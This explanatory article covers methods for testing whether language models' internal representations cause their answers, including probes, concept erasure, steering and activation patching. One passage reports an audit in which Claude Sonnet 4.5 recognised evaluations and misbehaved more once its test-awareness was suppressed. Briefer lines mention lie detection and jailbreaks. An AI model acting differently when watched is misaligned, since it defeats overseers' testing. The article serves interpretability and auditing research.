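# Verifying that internal representations cause a language model's correct answers, from test prompts to real use

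## What it means for a representation to drive an answer

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by the computation inside it, not only by its inputs and outputs. For language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the result is usually a claim that a particular internal pattern or set of components is how the model reaches a certain kind of answer. Researchers test such a claim by changing the model's internals while it processes a text and recording how the output changes. The claim needs to be stated carefully before it is tested, because a model can reach a correct answer in several ways that can't be distinguished by its inputs and outputs alone.

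*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Anthropic's model Claude continues with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the obvious explanation is that the model represents the animal as a spider and uses the fact that spiders have eight legs. This explanation is correct only if the words about spinning webs produce information inside the model that the animal is a spider, and a later part of the computation combines that information with the request for a number of legs. Replacing the spider information with information about an animal that has a different number of legs should then change the answer. Researchers call "spider" an intermediate, or bridge entity, and call the question a two-hop question because it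 chains two facts.

The model could also answer "8" without working out which animal is meant. Training text about webs may mention eight legs often enough for the model to link the two directly, or the model may have memorised a nearly identical sentence. The phrase "number of legs" also has only a few likely continuations, whatever the animal. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, call a direct link between the subject and the answer a subject–object shortcut, and a guess from the wording of the question a relation–object shortcut. In their example, the model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to identify the year as 1984, then the host as the United States. But Johansson and the United States appear together in a lot of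 text, and "United States" is a fair guess whenever a sentence calls for a country.

Such shortcuts are common enough to spoil a test. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset allowed them. They built a replacement of 7,232 cases, keeping only those in which the subject and the answer never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents. These documents stood in for training data, which most developers do not publish. They then measured how often models that answered both single-fact questions correctly could also answer the combined question without writing down the intermediate answer. The best models managed about 80% when the intermediate answer was a country and only 5 or 6% when it was a year. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages will have changed. The gap between question types is more useful than the percentages because it shows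 that a model that chains facts on one kind of question may hardly do so on a similar-looking one.

### From text to a predicted token

Explaining where a model might represent "spider" requires describing the parts of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers that encodes the token's identity and position in the text. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each position, one layer after another. This running vector is called the residual stream. Early on, it holds little more than the identity of the token at that position, but by the last layer it holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

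Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $t'$ up to and including $t$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

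The head then multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and writes the result into the residual stream at $t$. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what information is moved to $t$.

The second part of the layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to length $d$. The entries of the longer intermediate vector are called neurons. Attention heads mostly move information between positions, while MLP blocks mostly transform it and retrieve stored facts.

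Neither part overwrites the residual stream. Both add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what each layer's two parts have added. Much of the field depends on this equation because it is a sum, so a researcher can remove one term, or replace it with its counterpart from another text, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

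The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is a convenient measure of how strongly the model favors one answer over another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

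In the spider prompt, the clue is complete at the token "webs", but the model makes its prediction one token later, at "is". Two arrangements would fit the two-step account. The layers might work out "spider" at "webs", and an attention head might then move it to "is". Or attention heads might move the separate parts of the clue to "is", where an MLP block combines them into "spider". A claim that the model "uses spider" is therefore vague unless it specifies a layer and a position.

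### Representations, features, probes and circuits

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a text. A representation is a pattern in activations that carries a particular piece of information, such as "the animal is a spider". The simplest place to look for a representation is a single neuron. This sometimes works, but more often neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several things with nothing obvious in common. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent many more concepts in a vector than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, since neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons.

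Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations instead. If a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$, then the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the output towards that concept. Many concepts fit this assumption well, but some have curved or multi-dimensional representations.

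A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions without naming the concepts beforehand. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large dictionary,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ at zero for any one text. Each direction is a learned feature, and researchers label it by reading the passages on which it is active. The vocabulary is slippery at this point. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, but they also warn that many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may have no causal role at all. It is safer to treat a learned feature as a direction that came out of training, with a label that someone has attached to it. A direction labelled "spider" might even contain a share of "8",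 in which case changing it would change the answer without any second step of reasoning.

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then collects activations from texts that have it and texts that lack it, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. Success on new texts shows that the activations contain the information in a readable form, but not that later layers use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares a pattern that later layers don't use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

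*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier studies of two-hop questions found cases in which a model retrieved the right intermediate but its higher layers often did not use it. Yang and colleagues, however, detected the intermediate more often on the kinds of question where models combined facts well, and the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which questions prone to shortcuts produced no internal trace of it. These findings are a good reason to look for the intermediate, but they are correlational, and a representation that tracked the model's success without contributing to it would produce the same pattern.

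A circuit describes the route information takes through a model, rather than the information itself. The model's computation can be drawn as a graph, with attention heads, MLP blocks or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is the part of this graph responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues identified one for the Mary-and-John sentences. It contains 26 attention heads at particular token positions, which make up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. This circuit covers a whole task, while other researchers trace circuits for one prompt at a time, which gives more detail about that prompt but less assurance about other prompts.

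### Right answers and correct inference

A correct inference is a right answer that the model reached through the computation the researcher has identified. Whether an answer qualifies therefore depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that the model goes through "spider", an "8" recalled from memory is a right answer but not a correct inference, even if the model recalls it reliably. A model may also represent "spider" properly but get the leg count wrong and say "6", so finding the intermediate representation does not guarantee a right answer.

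A model can also use both routes at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It found that the model reasons in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and also uses a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. For a prompt like this, the useful questions are how much of the answer depends on each route and whether the two-step route would be enough without the shortcut, rather than whether the model reasons or remembers.

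The distinction matters because a flawed method can give correct answers until the inputs change. *Opening the Black Box* describes models that handle arithmetic as if the order of the numbers made no difference. This causes errors in subtraction but not in addition, so a test containing only additions would never reveal the flaw. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs on a test may run very different computations, one general and the other brittle.

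*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a competition. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of alteration, such as new numbers. They must predict whether the model will still be right on the altered versions, and they may inspect its internals to do so. Early results suggest that this is hard. On a sample of the data, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69%. The probe's score had a margin of error of 7.5 points, so it was barely distinguishable from chance.

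The competition scores robustness, which is related to correct inference but different from it, since a model that memorised every variant would pass. Still, buyers often want to know about robustness. Štefánik and colleagues have in mind the ordinary case of a laboratory or tutoring company that has to choose between models with similar scores, when those scores cannot show which models will fail on a harmless rewording.

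### Realistic models and realistic inputs

Researchers often describe a finding as going "beyond controlled settings" or holding "in the wild". These phrases can mean that the model is realistic, because people use it or because it learned from ordinary text rather than a toy task. They can also mean that the inputs are realistic, because people or working software produced them for some reason other than the study. Many studies meet only one of these conditions.

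*Interpretability in the Wild* examined a behaviour that GPT-2 small had learned from ordinary text, not one that researchers had planted, which was a real advance on toy models. However, its sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The spider experiment used far stronger production models, and replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". But the systematic version of that test also used artificial inputs, 50 short factual prompts written for the purpose.

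| Study | Model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Sentences from 15 templates |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, then in production | Short prompts picked as case studies |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 | 50 short two-hop prompts, for the test of intermediates |
| Aghzal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model | Pages from live websites |

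Short prompts are useful because a researcher comparing two runs needs texts that differ in only one respect, and templates supply them. The drawback is that nobody knows how typical the successes are. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases existence proofs and a biased sample.

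The study in the last row of the table makes the opposite compromise. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) let a small model operate live websites by choosing from a list of the actions available on each page. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions before the model had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, the probe rated the invented one as more suspect 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

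That would count as a success in a template study. But when Aghzal and colleagues slightly changed how the prompt listed the actions, the direction lost much of its effect. The source of the model's information also varied between cases. In half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same value earlier in the session, so it could recover that value from its record of past actions even after the researchers had corrupted the list. A template would have hidden both problems by keeping the format and the source fixed.

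Anyone who relies on an interpretability finding takes on this risk. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces failures in deployment to a mismatch between what the evidence establishes and what the claim implies. An experiment on 50 prompts can show that a model is able to use an intermediate result, but an auditor usually needs to know whether the model does use it on customers' documents. If a company running a web agent had installed the direction from the website study as a safeguard, routine tidying of the action list could have disabled most of the safeguard without triggering an error message.

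## State the causal claim and see what the evidence supports

The claim that a model "uses spider" to reach "8" is too vague to test, because it leaves out what a researcher should change and what effect to expect. A testable claim has five parts: on *these inputs*, changing *this variable* at *this place in the model* in *this way* has *this effect on the output*. The table lists the five parts for the spider prompt. The layer number is only an example.

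| Blank | Filled in for the spider prompt | What could go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Short English prompts that describe an animal and ask how many legs it has | Readers might assume that the claim covers customers' documents |
| Variable | Which animal the clue describes | The changed pattern might also contain the number of legs |
| Place | Residual stream after layer 20, at the token "is" | Information at "webs" might never reach the prediction |
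| Change | Swap in the vector from a matching prompt about an ant | Setting the vector to zero would also erase the request for a number |
| Effect | The logit of "6" rises above the logit of "8", which does not happen after a random change of the same size | Any large disturbance could make "8" less likely |

Filling in the blanks can expose a weakness in an experiment before anyone runs it. In this example, the model may already have worked out "6" by layer 20 when it processes the prompt about the ant. Swapping in the whole vector would then copy the answer as well as the animal, and the output would change even if later layers didn't use the animal. The researcher would have to pick an earlier layer, or change only the part of the vector that identifies the animal.

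*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), includes a checklist that covers many of the same points. Researchers using it also list the explanations they haven't ruled out and report whether they varied the prompt templates, random seeds and type of ablation. The checklist's main purpose is to compare the strength of a claim with the strength of its evidence, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level scheme.

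### What each kind of evidence supports

Pearl's causal ladder has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung cannot by itself establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with chat models' refusal of harmful requests.

Suppose a researcher collects prompts that a model refused and prompts that it complied with, records an activation $h$ for each, and finds that $h$ helps to predict the outcome $y$:

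$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

This association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. For example, the activation might reflect violent vocabulary, which is common in requests the model refuses.

To intervene, the researcher sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $p(y)$. Pearl's "do" notation means that the researcher, not the prompt, set the value. If the refusal rate changes, the researcher can say that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the model refuses only through $h$, or that the same intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

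A counterfactual concerns one event that has already happened. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, a researcher might ask which change to the activation would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that run on that prompt. Pearl's method for finding it is to infer the background factors behind what happened, change the variable, and work out the result with those factors held fixed.

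Rerunning a prompt with one vector changed shows what the model would have done with that vector. But people usually want to know about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as dangerous, and nobody knows exactly which vector it would have had in that case. Joshi and colleagues treat as open the question of when activation patching in a transformer amounts to a true counterfactual.

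Papers often use wording that suggests a higher rung than their methods reach. Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and it marked 53.5% as open to a stronger reading than the method supports. Most of these claims described the result of an intervention on a model with phrases like "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. The percentage is uncertain, because seven models that classified the same claims from a fixed prompt gave figures from 34% to 66%. It also measures only wording, so it doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong.

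The vocabulary varies even within this paper. Its guide for classifying claims puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, while its checklist puts "X encodes Y" on the association rung. A reader of "layer 12 encodes sentiment" can't tell which is meant, so filling in the five blanks is safer than relying on a verb.

### Whether the evidence settles the claim, and where it applies

An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if a researcher could compute it exactly. For the spider claim, it could be the average change that the swap causes in the gap between the logits of "8" and "6" over all prompts of the stated kind. The accuracy of a probe for "spider" is a different estimand, and measuring it more precisely won't reveal the effect of the swap.

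An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence rules out all but one answer. Suppose a probe predicts refusal perfectly. Changing the activation it reads might change refusal a great deal, or it might have no effect because something in an earlier layer produces both the activation and the refusal. The probe's results fit both possibilities, so they don't identify the effect. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so telling them apart requires a different test, such as using a magnet.

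If every positive text in a dataset is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, researchers cannot use that dataset alone to separate a model's representation of sentiment from its representation of topic. Convincing feature labels are not enough to establish what a model represents either, because automatic labelling can score well even on untrained networks.

Transportability is whether a causal effect measured in one setting also holds in another. The correction for the web agent's invented actions was a real effect, but it weakened when the format of the action list changed. Causal inference has formal conditions for when effects carry over, but according to Joshi and colleagues, interpretability researchers have largely not adopted them.

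Some researchers think a method that works doesn't need such guarantees. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by the company's interpretability team, argues for judging methods by their success on "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of the mechanism around it.

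Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to other inputs, and often it doesn't. Edits to a model's stored facts stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Researchers who know which assumption a method depends on can check it before deployment.

The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Google DeepMind also warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and urges researchers to test their methods on different inputs. The post describes a core difficulty of work on test awareness as making sure that the awareness, and not a side effect of the intervention, explains the change in behaviour. This is a question about identifiability, though the post doesn't use that term. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested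 whether their framework predicts failures in advance.

The pragmatic argument is strong for an audit, because a poorly understood method can still find misbehaviour that people can examine directly. It is much weaker for a safeguard that has to keep working on inputs nobody has tested.

### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, a researcher can erase the information and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed an early version of this test. They studied BERT, a 2018 model from Google that predicts words from the text on both sides. They took the activation from which BERT predicts a word and trained a linear classifier to read a property from it, such as the word's part of speech. Then they removed the directions that the classifier relied on. For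 a single direction $w$, the removal is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The old classifier can no longer read anything along $w$, but a new one might succeed by using other directions. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the procedure until new classifiers do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before the erasure, a high figure because the words were visible in its input. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech reduced its accuracy to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 56%. Erasing information about where phrases begin and end did not reduce accuracy, although probes could read that information with 83 to 85% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the property's importance to BERT's predictions.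 Joshi and colleagues mistakenly cite this work as showing that erasing part-of-speech information had minimal effect on BERT, when the erasure that had no effect was of phrase boundaries.

Later researchers found that INLP erases too much. One reason is that probes pick up information other than their target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider an activation with one part, $z_p$, that holds a person's gender and another, $z_m$, that holds the person's profession. A clean probe for gender would compute $w_p \cdot z_p$. They proved that if profession also happens to separate the genders among the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary, training produces

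$$w_p \cdot z_p + w_m \cdot z_m, \qquad w_m \neq 0$$

This happens even when gender information alone would give perfect accuracy, because the extra term moves the two classes further apart. Erasing the probe's direction then damages information about profession. A classifier that never used gender gets worse at predicting professions, so an amnesic test wrongly suggests that the classifier relied on gender.

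The number of directions is another problem. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a more economical eraser, based on a proof that no linear classifier can beat guessing exactly when every class has the same average activation. It makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that meets this condition:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W \left(h - \mathbb{E}[h]\right)$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase coarse part-of-speech labels, while INLP removed 360. Erasing this information did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so a researcher using INLP could have filled in the "place" blank with the wrong layer.

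In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the original test with INLP, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each method erased fine-grained part-of-speech information.

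| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| INLP, rerun | 765 | 15% | 5% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65% | 94% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71% | 94% |

In the rerun, removing random directions hurt BERT more than INLP did, so INLP provided no evidence that BERT used parts of speech. The gentler methods did provide evidence of this, but the drop was 23 to 29 points instead of 82.

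Even the smaller drop is hard to interpret. LEACE removes all linear information about a label, including information that belongs to correlated features, so the concern Kumar and colleagues raised still applies. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that erasing coarse parts of speech reduced accuracy mainly on conjunctions, pronouns and determiners such as "the", and didn't change accuracy on verbs. English has so few determiners that knowing a word is a determiner nearly identifies it. Erasing the category may therefore have erased much of the information about which word it was.

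### Steering along a probe's direction

A researcher can also push an activation along a probe's direction, rather than erasing information, and see whether the answer changes to match. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) did this at eight points in the training of six Pythia models, which are open research models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its four types of artificial task contrasted answer formats, added distracting cues, set the right answer against the model's prior expectations, or introduced interference from a related but wrong pattern.

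The probes were nearly perfect from the first checkpoint, at training step 1,000. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.990 at every model size. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length one, to the activation that the probe read. The outcome was $e$, the average change in the gap between the logit of the correct token and the highest other logit. Random directions of the same length, added at the same place, gave a mean effect $\mu_{\text{null}}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ for comparison:

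$$z_e = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}$$

A $z_e$ of 2 therefore means that the probe's direction helped the correct answer by two standard deviations more than the average random direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, $z_e$ was between −2 and 2. Four of the other five results were below −2, all within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was 2.49, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about one result above 2 and one below −2 among 48 results, so it can easily explain the positive result but less easily the four negative ones.

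The early failures to steer are not very informative, because the models could barely do the tasks at that stage. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. The end of training is a better test, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model's scores had reached 0.97 by then. Steering along the probe's direction still did no better than steering along a random one.

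With the five blanks filled in, the finding is that on four families of artificial prompts, adding a probe's direction at one layer of a Pythia model rarely moves the answer score more than adding a random direction does. This is a much narrower claim than that the models don't use the information, because a probe finds the direction that best separates its training examples, and later layers may read the same information along a different one. Steering along a probe's direction can also work, as it did for the web agent on the original format of its action list. A high probe score therefore doesn't show whether a model uses the information. Researchers have also found information in Claude that is present but unused.

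The measurements were also coarse for the larger models. The largest average effect anywhere in the grid was 0.016 logits, while a random edit typically moved the score by about 0.03 in the two largest models. An effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise, so the 16 results from those models are better described as unresolved than as zero. Xun found no response to stronger edits either, which makes it less likely that the original edits were too weak.

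The paper's title suggests that representations become readable first and causal later. Before collecting the data, Xun preregistered two hypotheses, that the onset would shift steadily with model size and that development would follow a consistent trend over training. The results for both were indeterminate. A replication on two models from another open family, OLMo-2, pointed in the same direction but rated only "weak" under the study's own rules. The evidence that the representations are readable is strong throughout, but in these models, using the probe's direction to change the answer never became reliable, even at the end of training.

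## Choose an intervention and measure its effect

Xun changed activations by adding a direction to them. Researchers can also overwrite an activation with one from another text (activation patching), remove a component's output, or change what a single later component receives. These interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Researchers usually start with activation patching because it lets them change one fact about the input and keep the rest the same.

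### Activation patching on one sentence

Wang and colleagues, for example, use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task, called indirect object identification, is to name the person who receives the drink, in this case "Mary". Patching needs a second prompt with the same number of tokens but a different answer. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" makes the correct answer "John". Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the altered version the corrupted prompt.

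Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the procedure into three runs:

1. Clean run: process the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Corrupted run: process the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: process the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value and let the later layers run as usual.

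If the output moves back towards "Mary", the activation carries information that distinguishes the two sentences, and later layers use it. Repeating the third run for each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads shows where that information affects the output.

The logits in this table are invented for illustration. The last row shows the reverse swap, which puts the same head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run.

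| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted | 11.5 | 14.5 | −3.0 | 0.00 |
| Corrupted prompt, clean output for one head | 13.2 | 13.6 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Clean prompt, corrupted output for the same head | 14.7 | 11.8 | 2.9 | 0.91 |

The normalised logit difference places each result on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean run. With $LD$ as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John",

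$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-0.4 - (-3.0)}{3.5 - (-3.0)} = \frac{2.6}{6.5} = 0.40$$

Restoring this one head therefore closes 40% of the gap between the two runs.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The invented head looks important under denoising because it restores 40% of the difference, but noising it removes only 9%, which makes it look almost dispensable.

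Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates to explain such disagreements in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose components A and B both feed component C, which produces the answer.

| Circuit | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

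A researcher using only denoising would miss A and B in the AND circuit, and one using only noising would miss them in the OR circuit. The invented head behaves like part of an OR circuit because another head can supply most of the same information.

Both arrangements occur in real models. A head that works on the output of an earlier head forms something like an AND circuit with it, while redundant heads form an OR circuit. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that normally copy the remaining name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, so a noising test would have made the name movers seem almost irrelevant.

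Denoising has a different weakness. Restoring a late component can bring back the correct answer without showing which earlier components computed it, because an activation saved from layer 10 of the clean run, for example, already contains the results of the layers before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", even though the model needs the head to recognise the phrase.

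### What the second prompt leaves out

Patching can only trace information that differs between the two prompts. Both prompts in the example contain the same names and call for a name, so a head that detects that a name should come next would show no effect, even if it is important. Zhang and Nanda found that this can hide even the main parts of a known circuit. When they corrupted sentences by changing the second mention of the repeated name, patching single heads found only one of the three name movers. Almost every version of the method found all three when they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones.

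An older way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its key tokens, which doesn't require a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise also disrupted how the model normally works. On clean sentences, the name mover heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name. After a name swap, they keep this pattern with the names reversed, but after noise they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

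Patching gives different results after noise than after a swap. Some heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring their clean outputs recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but about half of it after noise. In a separate experiment on factual recall, noise made the most important layers of a larger model stand out two to five times as much as a swap did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever two prompts can be matched token for token.

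### Choosing an outcome measure

The logit difference is useful for exploring a model because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, and it shows partial effects. In the invented example, denoising leaves "John" slightly ahead, so a count of correct answers would show no change.

The logit difference can also give a high score to a patch that only damages the model. Suppose a patch left the model with no preference between the names. The difference would rise from −3.0 to 0, giving a normalised score of 0.46, which is higher than the score of the head that carried real information. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. For the invented head, the logit of "Mary" rises by 1.7 and the logit of "John" falls by 0.9, so the patch strengthens the right answer as well as weakening the wrong one.

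The probability of the right answer is a more intuitive measure than the logit difference, but it can miss components that work against the answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads, which make the model less likely to output the name they attend to. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 3%, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most three percentage points on average. That was close to the smallest effect their test could detect, and it missed one of the two heads. The test found both when they used the logit difference instead.

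KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the one from the clean run, adding up the differences over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the model's output distributions with and without the intervention are identical, and it grows as they differ, even if the change makes the right answer more likely. This is useful for judging a whole circuit, because a circuit that leaves out the heads working against the answer can otherwise look better than it is. But KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task.

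People usually care about accuracy ultimately, but it depends on what counts as correct. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on 99.3% of their sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which treats the correct name as the expected next token, reports 79.7% for the same model. The gap suggests that on many sentences the model's most likely next token is neither name.

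Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so it is better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis than to searching for components. For example, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, remove a whole circuit and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same types.

### What replaces a removed component

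To remove a component, a researcher has to replace its output with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it isn't neutral. Later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, and setting the output to zero removes that offset too.

Mean ablation instead replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They averaged separately for each template, so the averages kept the grammar but lost information about which name appeared twice.

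The third option, resampling, replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt, which makes it a form of activation patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays the argument that resampling is preferable because zeros and averages both take a model too far from activations it could produce.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the value used to replace an activation helps determine which question the experiment answers. Zero ablation suits a claim that includes how the model predicts that a name should come next, while mean ablation suits a claim about how it selects the name, given that a name should come next.

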